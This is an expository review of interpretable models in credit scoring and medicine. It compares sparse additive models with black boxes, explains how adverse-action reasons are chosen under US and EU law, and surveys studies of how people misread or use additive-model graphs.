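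One of their complaints about pairwise terms seems mistaken. The heatmap for income and loan size added risk for people with high incomes and small loans, which they say makes no financial sense. But a heatmap shows only a correction to the two single-input curves, which ran in the expected directions. The correction could mean that a high income and a small loan together lower the risk by less than the sum of their separate effects.

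Boosted trees do win on some loan data. The German Credit dataset, a standard test with 1,000 applicants, is one of the six on which *FlagGAM* was tested:

| Model | AUC, German Credit |
| --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.815 |
| EBM without pairwise terms | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 0.785 |
| FlagGAM | 0.775 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 |

These are averages over 1,000 random splits, so the order is unlikely to come from one lucky split. However, every split reused the same 1,000 people. XGBoost ranked about 40 more of every thousand pairs correctly than the sparse model. Some of that gap may come from interactions, which neither additive model could use.

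None of these datasets is as large or detailed as a big bank's own records, where a complicated model may have a larger advantage.

### Testing explanations on credit files

A lender that finds a black box more accurate still has to explain its refusals. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested how well explanation tools do this. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and used credit bureau records for a representative sample of Americans from 2009 to 2017. Seven companies applied their tools to the same set of models, which ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers also tested some free tools.

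Each tool had to name the features behind an applicant's refusal. In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants with similar values for those features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In another, they changed the named features in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared that fall with the effect of changing randomly chosen features and with the effect of changing features closely correlated with the named ones.

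Some tools passed both tests, even on the complicated models. Others did no better than picking features at random. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger on complicated models, so the choice of tool matters more for a lender that uses such a model.

The better tools also mostly agreed once the researchers grouped related features. One tool might attribute a refusal to mortgage payments 30 days late and another to payments 60 days late, but the refusal letter could describe both as late mortgage payments. Much of the disagreement between explanation methods may therefore matter less to borrowers than it first appears.

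This is some of the best evidence for explained black boxes in lending, and it counts against Rudin's view that their explanations can't be trusted. But it shows only that some tools beat random choices, since nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal. The credit bureau had also hidden the names of many features, so the researchers couldn't check whether the tools would produce sensible letters, and they didn't assess whether a model readable by design would have served borrowers better.

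### Turning points into reasons

With an additive score, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal without a separate explanation tool. The lender must choose a reference value, but it can then subtract the applicant's points for each input from that value and list the inputs with the largest shortfalls.

Here is an invented scorecard on which more points mean a safer borrower and applicants need 110 to pass. This applicant has 80:

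| Input | Applicant | Average | Best attainable | Below average | Below best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 30 | 50 | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 35 | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 130 | 190 | 50 | 110 |

If the lender compares the applicant with the average, the main reason is late payments, followed by a short credit history. If it compares the applicant with the best attainable score, the main reason is the short history, followed by heavy use of credit. A letter listing two reasons would include late payments only in the first case.

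Both lists are faithful to the model, and each column adds up exactly to the applicant's total shortfall. The first list compares the applicant with the average, so it shows how the applicant differs from other people. Its numbers are the same as SHAP's would be for this model, with the signs reversed. The second list compares the applicant with the best attainable score, so it shows where the applicant has the most points left to gain. This comparison favors inputs with a wide range of points, so a lender that used it would probably give "short credit history" as a reason to nearly every young applicant.

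The applicant can't learn from either list how to get approved. A perfect payment record would add 25 points, for a total of 105, which is still too low. Using less credit could add 35, for a total of 115. So fixing only the main problem in the first list wouldn't get the applicant approved. A lender could easily add this information to its letters, since anyone with the scorecard can work it out.

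Chen and colleagues' program picks the two groups of inputs that add most to the final score, then the two largest steps within each group, without using either reference. But a group's probability can never be zero, so the group always contributes something. Suppose a group has a weight of 3 and its probability varies only between 0.5 and 0.6. It adds at least 1.5 to everyone's score and could appear among the main reasons for almost every refusal, even though its contribution barely differs between applicants.

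Another problem is that the listed reasons can overlap. In their example, two of the four reasons for an applicant with a 95.2% risk of default are that the person's accounts are on average 48 months old or less, and that they are on average 69 months old or less. Both are thresholds on the same variable, so a lender should combine them before ranking the reasons.

Chen and colleagues also criticize the notes that come with proprietary credit scores. One note lists using less than 30% of the available credit as a strength, and another lists having fewer than five accounts as a possible risk. The two are compatible, because someone who opens another account without spending more will use a smaller share of the total limit. Chen and colleagues say they seem contradictory, because the consumer can't tell whether to use more credit or less. The notes also don't show how much each factor counts,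 which is a real problem for the consumer.

### The law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The regulation, as quoted in a bankers' forum thread called *reg b adverse action*, requires the lender's statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Citing the lender's internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

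The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most consumer lending rules, provides the official commentary on the regulation in *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014). If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives for denying credit must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. A lender whose explanation tool identifies those factors no better than chance would therefore risk breaking the law with its denial letters.

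The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons and doesn't prescribe either. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, as in the first list above. The other compares the applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 37 points for late payments, 18 for length of history, 35 for credit in use and 20 for recent applications, for a total of 110. The applicant's shortfalls are then 7, 8, 10 and 5, so the main reason is heavy use of credit.

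The three reference points therefore produce three different main reasons for the same refusal, and the law expressly accepts two of these reference points. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either approved method. A lender that uses the best attainable score should check this on its own applicants, because in this example it ranks the reasons differently from both approved methods. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of credit history" is enough, even though a GAM could show exactly how many points that factor took off the score.

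The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. In 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complicated for them to understand. In 2023, it said that lenders can't tick the closest item on the government's sample form if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and they were still listed there as withdrawn in June 2026.

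Even after the withdrawal, the Act and Regulation B require specific reasons, and neither exempts complicated models. The withdrawal covered 67 documents at once, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that it isn't necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice. But lenders can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view, and may reasonably expect it to enforce the requirement less actively.

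### The law in the European Union

European law regulates these decisions through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions. Rudin objected that these rules require only an explanation, not a readable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled in two relevant cases.

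The first case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies therefore can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to the lender.

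The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That largely answers Rudin's worry about inaccurate explanations, since an account of principles the model didn't use wouldn't qualify. A complex formula isn't enough either, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed their result might be enough.

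A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. This makes secrecy harder to use as a complete defense, although the applicant may still not get to see the model.

Neither ruling requires a readable model. A lender with a black box can rerun it with different data and report what would have changed the result. A lender with a sparse GAM could send the applicant the whole scorecard, but it should still show how the points applied to that person, because a court might treat the card alone as just a formula.

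Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

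The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the date when Article 86, the right to an explanation, would start to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems like these until as late as December 2, 2027. The proposal would delay the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Lenders should therefore check the current text before assuming that the right to an explanation is also delayed.

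### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin would go further than either legal system. The stronger of Rudin's two proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Rudin compares selling a black box in that situation to false advertising. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model, to replace the income they would get from licensing a secret one.

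On the FICO data, such a rule would have excluded XGBoost. Other cases would be harder, because someone has to decide how close counts as equal. On the German Credit data, the EBM's AUC was 0.023 below XGBoost's, and the sparse model's was 0.040 below. A regulator might accept the first gap and not the second, but the EBM is much harder to read than the sparse model. The answer could also change if the lender measured calibration, or defaults at its own approval cutoff, instead of AUC.

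Rudin would allow black boxes only where no transparent alternative exists. A lender can't prove that none exists, only that it searched and didn't find one. Even an exact solver rules out better models only within one class, and someone might publish a suitable model from another class a year later. The lender would then have to replace a system that was legal when it was built.

Small gains in accuracy can also be worth a lot in lending. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could lower the capital that banks must hold by 12.4% to 17%. Borrowers can benefit too, because a more accurate model may approve people whom a cruder one would wrongly refuse. The ban sacrifices none of these benefits where a readable model is as accurate as the black box, but banks and borrowers could lose them if the two are wrongly judged equal. Rudin also concedes that a ban applied too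 broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

According to Schwartz and colleagues, the European Banking Authority advises banks in a paper to avoid needlessly complex models when simpler ones give similar results. But the advice concerns the models that banks use to calculate how much capital to hold, and banks judge for themselves what counts as similar.

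Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. It wouldn't force anyone to give up a better model, and it would give regulators and customers a figure they rarely see now. It would also make lenders try a readable model at least once.

The weakness is that a lender could do a poor job of building the interpretable model. On the FICO data, a company could train logistic regression on the raw inputs, report an AUC of 0.771, and compare it with the 0.800 that XGBoost achieved with threshold features. XGBoost's apparent advantage of 0.029 would come entirely from preparing the inputs for one model and not the other. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep companies honest, but outsiders can't criticize a comparison on data they aren't allowed to see.

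A regulator could deal with this by requiring the same inputs for both models and naming at least one modern method, such as an EBM or FastSparse, that every lender must try. It could also rerun a sample of the comparisons itself. Fitting the extra models would take a few minutes of computing, so the main expense would be analysts' time. That makes the reporting duty much easier to defend than the ban, even though a lender could publish an embarrassing result and keep using its black box.

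## What goes wrong when people read an additive model?

Making lenders try a readable model does little good if people misread it. An additive model's graphs show exactly how it calculates a score, but people usually also want to learn things like which inputs matter or what would happen if an input changed.

### Trading weight between similar inputs

Suppose a hospital tests each patient's creatinine in the morning and again in the evening, and the two results agree for 98 patients in 100. These three models all add 1 to the score when both results are high:

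| Weights for morning and evening | Both high | Only morning high | Only evening high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Only 2 patients in 100 get different scores from the three models, so the data give little reason to prefer one. But a doctor would interpret the models very differently. The evening test looks useless with weights of 1 and 0, while high evening creatinine looks protective with weights of 2 and −1.

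The choice among the three models depends largely on the training method. FastSparse would pick weights of 1 and 0, because using both inputs adds a second ℓ0 penalty. A penalty on squared weights comes to 1, 0.5 and 5 for the three models, so it favors the even split. The lasso penalty comes to 1, 1 and 3, which rules out only the last model. Without a penalty, a few unusual patients could produce any of the three.

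Negative weights like this occur in practice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a model of apartment prices in which more total rooms lowered the predicted price. The model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, and the negative weight compensated for the overlap. The researchers worried that readers would think the weight was a mistake.

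Overlap can also involve more than two inputs. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained a GA2M that included the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The scale adds up scores for eye opening, speech and movement, and the model had a curve for the total and one for each part. Raising each part's curve by 0.1 per point and lowering the total's by 0.1 per point would not change any prediction. A doctor therefore has to read all four curves together, which removes much of the benefit of having separate graphs.

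The simplest remedy is to combine or drop overlapping inputs before training. For example, the hospital could use only the higher of the two creatinine results. It could also forbid negative weights where they make no medical sense, although the model could still either put all the weight on one result or split it evenly between them. Using fewer inputs also helps. In the house-price experiment with ten added correlated inputs, the sparse program FAST still showed a sudden drop that an EBM had spread across so many inputs that it was no longer visible.

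### What a sparse model leaves out

Dropping an input can hide something a reader needs to know. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary EBM with a sparser version that always grows its next tree on the most useful input. On the Florida data used to study COMPAS, the ordinary and sparser versions had nearly the same AUC (0.743 and 0.745). The ordinary EBM's graphs showed clear effects of race and sex, while the sparser version's showed almost none. A regulator who saw only the sparser model might conclude that race made no difference, when the model could be using other inputs correlated with race instead.

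The sparser version also predicted worse for some small groups. On the Florida data, its loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them. For the 11 Native American defendants, its loss was 2.3% lower. On census income data, its loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for 271 people in the "other" race category, but the increase for Black people was about the same as the overall increase.

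These numbers are weak evidence that sparsity generally harms minorities. But the mechanism is plausible, because a feature that applies to few people can do little to reduce the total loss. FastSparse's ℓ0 penalty is even more likely to exclude rare features, but Chang and colleagues' sparser EBM had no such penalty, so their results don't show how much harm FastSparse would do.

Chang and colleagues recommend using a dense model to look for bias. A bank could fit an EBM that includes the applicant's sex, use it only to study its graphs, and make decisions with the sparse model. In the Florida example, a dense model would have drawn attention to the race effect, but it wouldn't have shown which model was right about race. Chang and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to tell. The bank should also measure the sparse model's errors separately for each group, which requires no graphs.

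### Curves that reflect treatment

Asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia because of the care asthmatics received. Treatment can also change the shape of a curve. In Chang and colleagues' EBM for deaths in intensive care, risk generally rose with systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these values.

Suppose doctors give a mild drug to patients with a pressure of 174, of whom 12% die, and a stronger drug to patients with a pressure of 176, of whom 10% die. The curve correctly drops between the two. But if a patient's pressure rose from 174 to 176 and the doctor didn't change the drug, the patient would be no safer.

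Some of these dips might not come from treatment. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones, generated by a model whose blood-pressure curve was smooth. The EBM's curve still jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. A doctor who suspects a treatment effect should therefore check the records for a change in treatment at that point.

No training method alone can turn these curves into causal effects, because the records don't show what would have happened to the same patients under different treatment. A randomized trial can measure that. Without one, a doctor has to use medical knowledge to redraw any dangerous curve, as with asthma.

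### Different curves from the same data

Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs in nine ways on ten datasets. Several methods were almost equally accurate but produced noticeably different curves. One method, FLAM, fits step functions and penalizes the size of their steps. On the Florida data, FLAM's curve showed no effect of length of stay in jail on the risk of reoffending, while a GAM with smooth splines showed the risk rising steeply with length of stay.

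To find out which methods could be trusted, the researchers made artificial outcomes from a GAM they had already fitted, so that they knew the true curves. They did this with five kinds of GAM and measured how closely each method recovered the truth. The last column gives each method's worst result across the five, averaged over six datasets, on a scale where 100 is the best method and 0 the worst:

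| Method | Average AUC | Worst-case match to the true curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 |
| XGBoost with one split per tree | 0.866 | 52 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 54 |
| Sparser EBM | 0.862 | 23 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 20 |

Each method tended to do best when the true curves came from the same kind of model as the method. Splines, for example, recovered smooth curves well but jumps badly. In the intensive-care data, the spline model underestimated some patients' risk because it smoothed over the sharp drop where someone had filled in missing oxygen readings with the average.

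Chang and colleagues recommend GAMs built from trees, and the EBM had the best total rank across their six criteria. But one criterion rewards using more inputs, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a short model. Without that criterion, XGBoost leads with a total of 9 (lower is better), and the EBM and FLAM nearly tie at 11.5 and 12. Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop EBMs.

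An easy precaution is to fit two very different kinds of GAM, such as one with splines and one with step functions, and be suspicious of any pattern that appears in only one. A more thorough check is to map the set of equally good models. Neither method can detect an error in the data that affects every model.

### When a pairwise term hides a single input's effect

A GA2M can also split the same effect between its curves and its heatmaps in different ways, as with the two drugs that are dangerous only together. Purification produces a single split by moving the average of each row and column of the pairwise table into the single-drug functions, then moving those functions' averages into the constant. Afterwards, every row and column of the table averages zero.

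The result depends on who is in the data. Here is the same model at two hospitals, assuming that patients take each drug independently of the other:

| Part of the model | Half of patients take each drug | A tenth of patients take each drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Either drug's own function, not taken | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| Either drug's own function, taken | +0.5 | +0.18 |
| Pairwise table, neither drug | +0.5 | +0.02 |
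| Pairwise table, one drug | −0.5 | −0.18 |
| Pairwise table, both drugs | +0.5 | +1.62 |

Both versions add 2 for patients on both drugs and 0 for everyone else. But taking drug A appears to add 1 at one hospital and 0.2 at the other, because the drug's graph shows its average effect across that hospital's patients. If patients on one drug are more likely to take the other, removing the row averages changes the column averages, so the program has to alternate between removing each until both stop changing.

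Purification doesn't affect accuracy, because it changes no predictions. But a doctor still has to read the heatmap to learn that drug A is harmless by itself.

### How far could a curve move?

Even a correctly divided effect is estimated from a limited number of patients, and the curve would look different if the hospital collected new data. The usual way to estimate how much it would change is to retrain the EBM on many random resamples of the data. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, found that this method can badly understate the uncertainty. On artificial data with five inputs, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% of the time.

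Their own method changes how the EBM learns. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree to the total, while theirs takes a running average of the trees. After many rounds, the height of a curve at any point settles to a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

height = Σ r_i y_i

Here y_i is the outcome for patient i and r_i is that patient's weight. If the outcomes have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the 95% confidence interval is

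height ± 1.96 × σ × √(Σ r_i²)

Suppose the model predicts length of stay, σ is 5 days, and the height of the curve at age 70 is a simple average over 100 patients, each with a weight of 0.01. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is 0.1, so the standard error is 0.5 days and the interval is about one day either way.

Averaging also shrinks the curves. Each tree fits what the current average leaves unexplained, so at the highest learning rate the average settles at half the true height, where the explained and unexplained parts are equal. One version of the method corrects this by doubling the curve. Another avoids it by ignoring an input's earlier trees when fitting a new tree to that input.

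The version that avoids shrinkage had close to 95% coverage with 5 to 20 inputs. But with five inputs, its intervals were nearly seven times as wide as those from resampling. Its predictions had 29% more error than the EBM's with five inputs and 72% more with 20. These results are for the model's total prediction. Fang and colleagues show good coverage for individual curves in an example with four inputs. Under their theory, halving the width of an interval takes about eight times as many patients, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

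The theory assumes that the outcome is a sum of single-input functions plus noise, that the noise is equally large for everyone, and that the true curves have no sudden jumps. It also limits the overlap between inputs. With 20 inputs, the overlap between any two must be below 1/19, where 1 means they are interchangeable. The morning and evening creatinine results would fail this test, so the guarantee doesn't cover the curves for closely related inputs, where it is most needed.

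Fang and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes and pairwise terms that share an input for later work, so a hospital could use their intervals for models of length of stay but not yet for models of death. A narrow interval also doesn't make a curve causal, since more data from the same hospitals would only make the asthma pattern look more certain.

### Can doctors and data scientists read the graphs?

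Hegselmann and colleagues tested their GA2M with 12 doctors at a German university hospital. The model predicted deaths in intensive care and had 34 curves and 34 heatmaps. After a ten-minute video, each doctor studied eight of these graphs, four of which contradicted medical knowledge, and judged 30 statements about them. One statement was that a breathing rate of around 20 had the lowest risk.

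The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Specialists got 89% and doctors still in training 78%. These scores are encouraging for people new to the method, but each graph had about four statements. If mistakes were independent, a doctor would get all four statements about a graph right less than half the time. Still, the doctors typically rated their own understanding as "certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

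The doctors disagreed almost completely about which graphs to keep. Their agreement scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Some kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution. This seriously weakens the argument that specialists can make a model safe by inspecting it, because the final model may depend on which specialist the hospital asks. A hospital could set rules for removing graphs beforehand and have several doctors decide together, but Hegselmann and colleagues didn't test whether that works.

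Several doctors complained about risks that fluctuated with small changes in an input. Koike similarly complains that learned curves are too irregular to check. Hegselmann and colleagues, whose program allowed up to 256 bins per input, suggest using fewer.

Data scientists have trouble with these graphs too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Six used an EBM's graphs and five used SHAP charts of boosted trees. The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which put a spike in the age graph. Four of the 11 noticed this problem, and only three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education.

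On average, the participants found between two and three of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One EBM user said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again giving each person either the EBM's graphs or the SHAP charts. People with the EBM's graphs answered more factual questions correctly, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. About half of each group saw doctored charts that presented the least important inputs as the most important. Among these people, those with the EBM's graphs were appropriately less confident in the model.

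This favors GAMs, but the comparison was between two software packages that differed in both their charts and their underlying models. Nori and Caruana, who co-wrote the study, also worked on EBMs. Better reading didn't lead to more caution about using the model. Participants rated its readiness for deployment similarly whichever charts they saw, doctored or not, and about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it.

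Only about 2% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the graph for a single input, even after a tutorial. The log-odds scale is probably part of the difficulty. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* reports a user study in which models on this scale gave people limited and misleading explanations, and proposes "linearised" additive models as a remedy. A hospital could also print the risks for a few typical patients beside each graph.

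More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. That suggests training might help, but experienced people may simply be more cautious.

### Fitting the model to the reader

Another possible remedy is to give different readers different graphs. *Gamut*, a study of an interactive display for GAMs, found that data scientists have different reasons for interpreting models and adapt their explanations to the audience. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could choose a suitable GAM for each person.

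The researchers trained 92 EBMs to predict bicycle rentals. All had similar accuracy but differed in their inputs, number of heatmaps, level of detail and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. The participants were 108 people with management experience. For 53 of them, a program learned their preferences from their ratings of sample models and picked a model to match. The other 55 got a model at random. Everyone then wrote five business insights based on the graphs.

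Personalization made no detectable difference. The insights scored 1.82 out of 6 with personalized models and 1.88 with random ones, and the two groups found their models about equally useful and easy to use.

Rosenberger and colleagues still conclude that people have distinct needs, partly because the program chose 44 different models for 53 people. But picking at random from the 92 available models would have produced about 40 different ones, so that count is poor evidence of real preferences. For now, an organization has little reason to maintain a separate model for each reader.

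### Do people make better decisions?

Reading a graph correctly is only useful if it leads to a better decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, some without help and the others with predictions from a linear model. A linear model is the simplest kind of additive model, though it has no curves to misread. This one used either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference had to come from the presentation.

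People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, and their own price estimates were no more accurate. Having any model improved the estimates for ordinary apartments. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

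Seeing a model's coefficients made people worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

The later experiments point to two remedies. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, visible coefficients no longer made them worse at catching the error. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the price, and among those who saw it, showing the coefficients made no clear difference. The evidence for the warning is stronger because the researchers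 assigned it at random within one experiment. A hospital could similarly flag unusual patients.

None of these user studies shows that people make better decisions with a readable model than with a black box. Rosenberger and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier research, and both concluded that explanations couldn't be credited with improving people's performance. Most of this evidence is indirect, however. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests with experts doing their real jobs, tests with people doing simplified tasks, and tests with no people at all, such as counting a model's inputs. The apartment experiments used simplified tasks. Hegselmann and colleagues recruited real doctors, but measured their understanding rather than their treatment of patients.

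The apartment experiments also support using readable models. The researchers knew which apartment the model would misprice because they had read its coefficients and seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to look for faults, whereas the participants were busy estimating a price. A hospital may therefore gain more from having a few specialists examine a model before anyone uses it than from showing its graphs to every doctor at the bedside.
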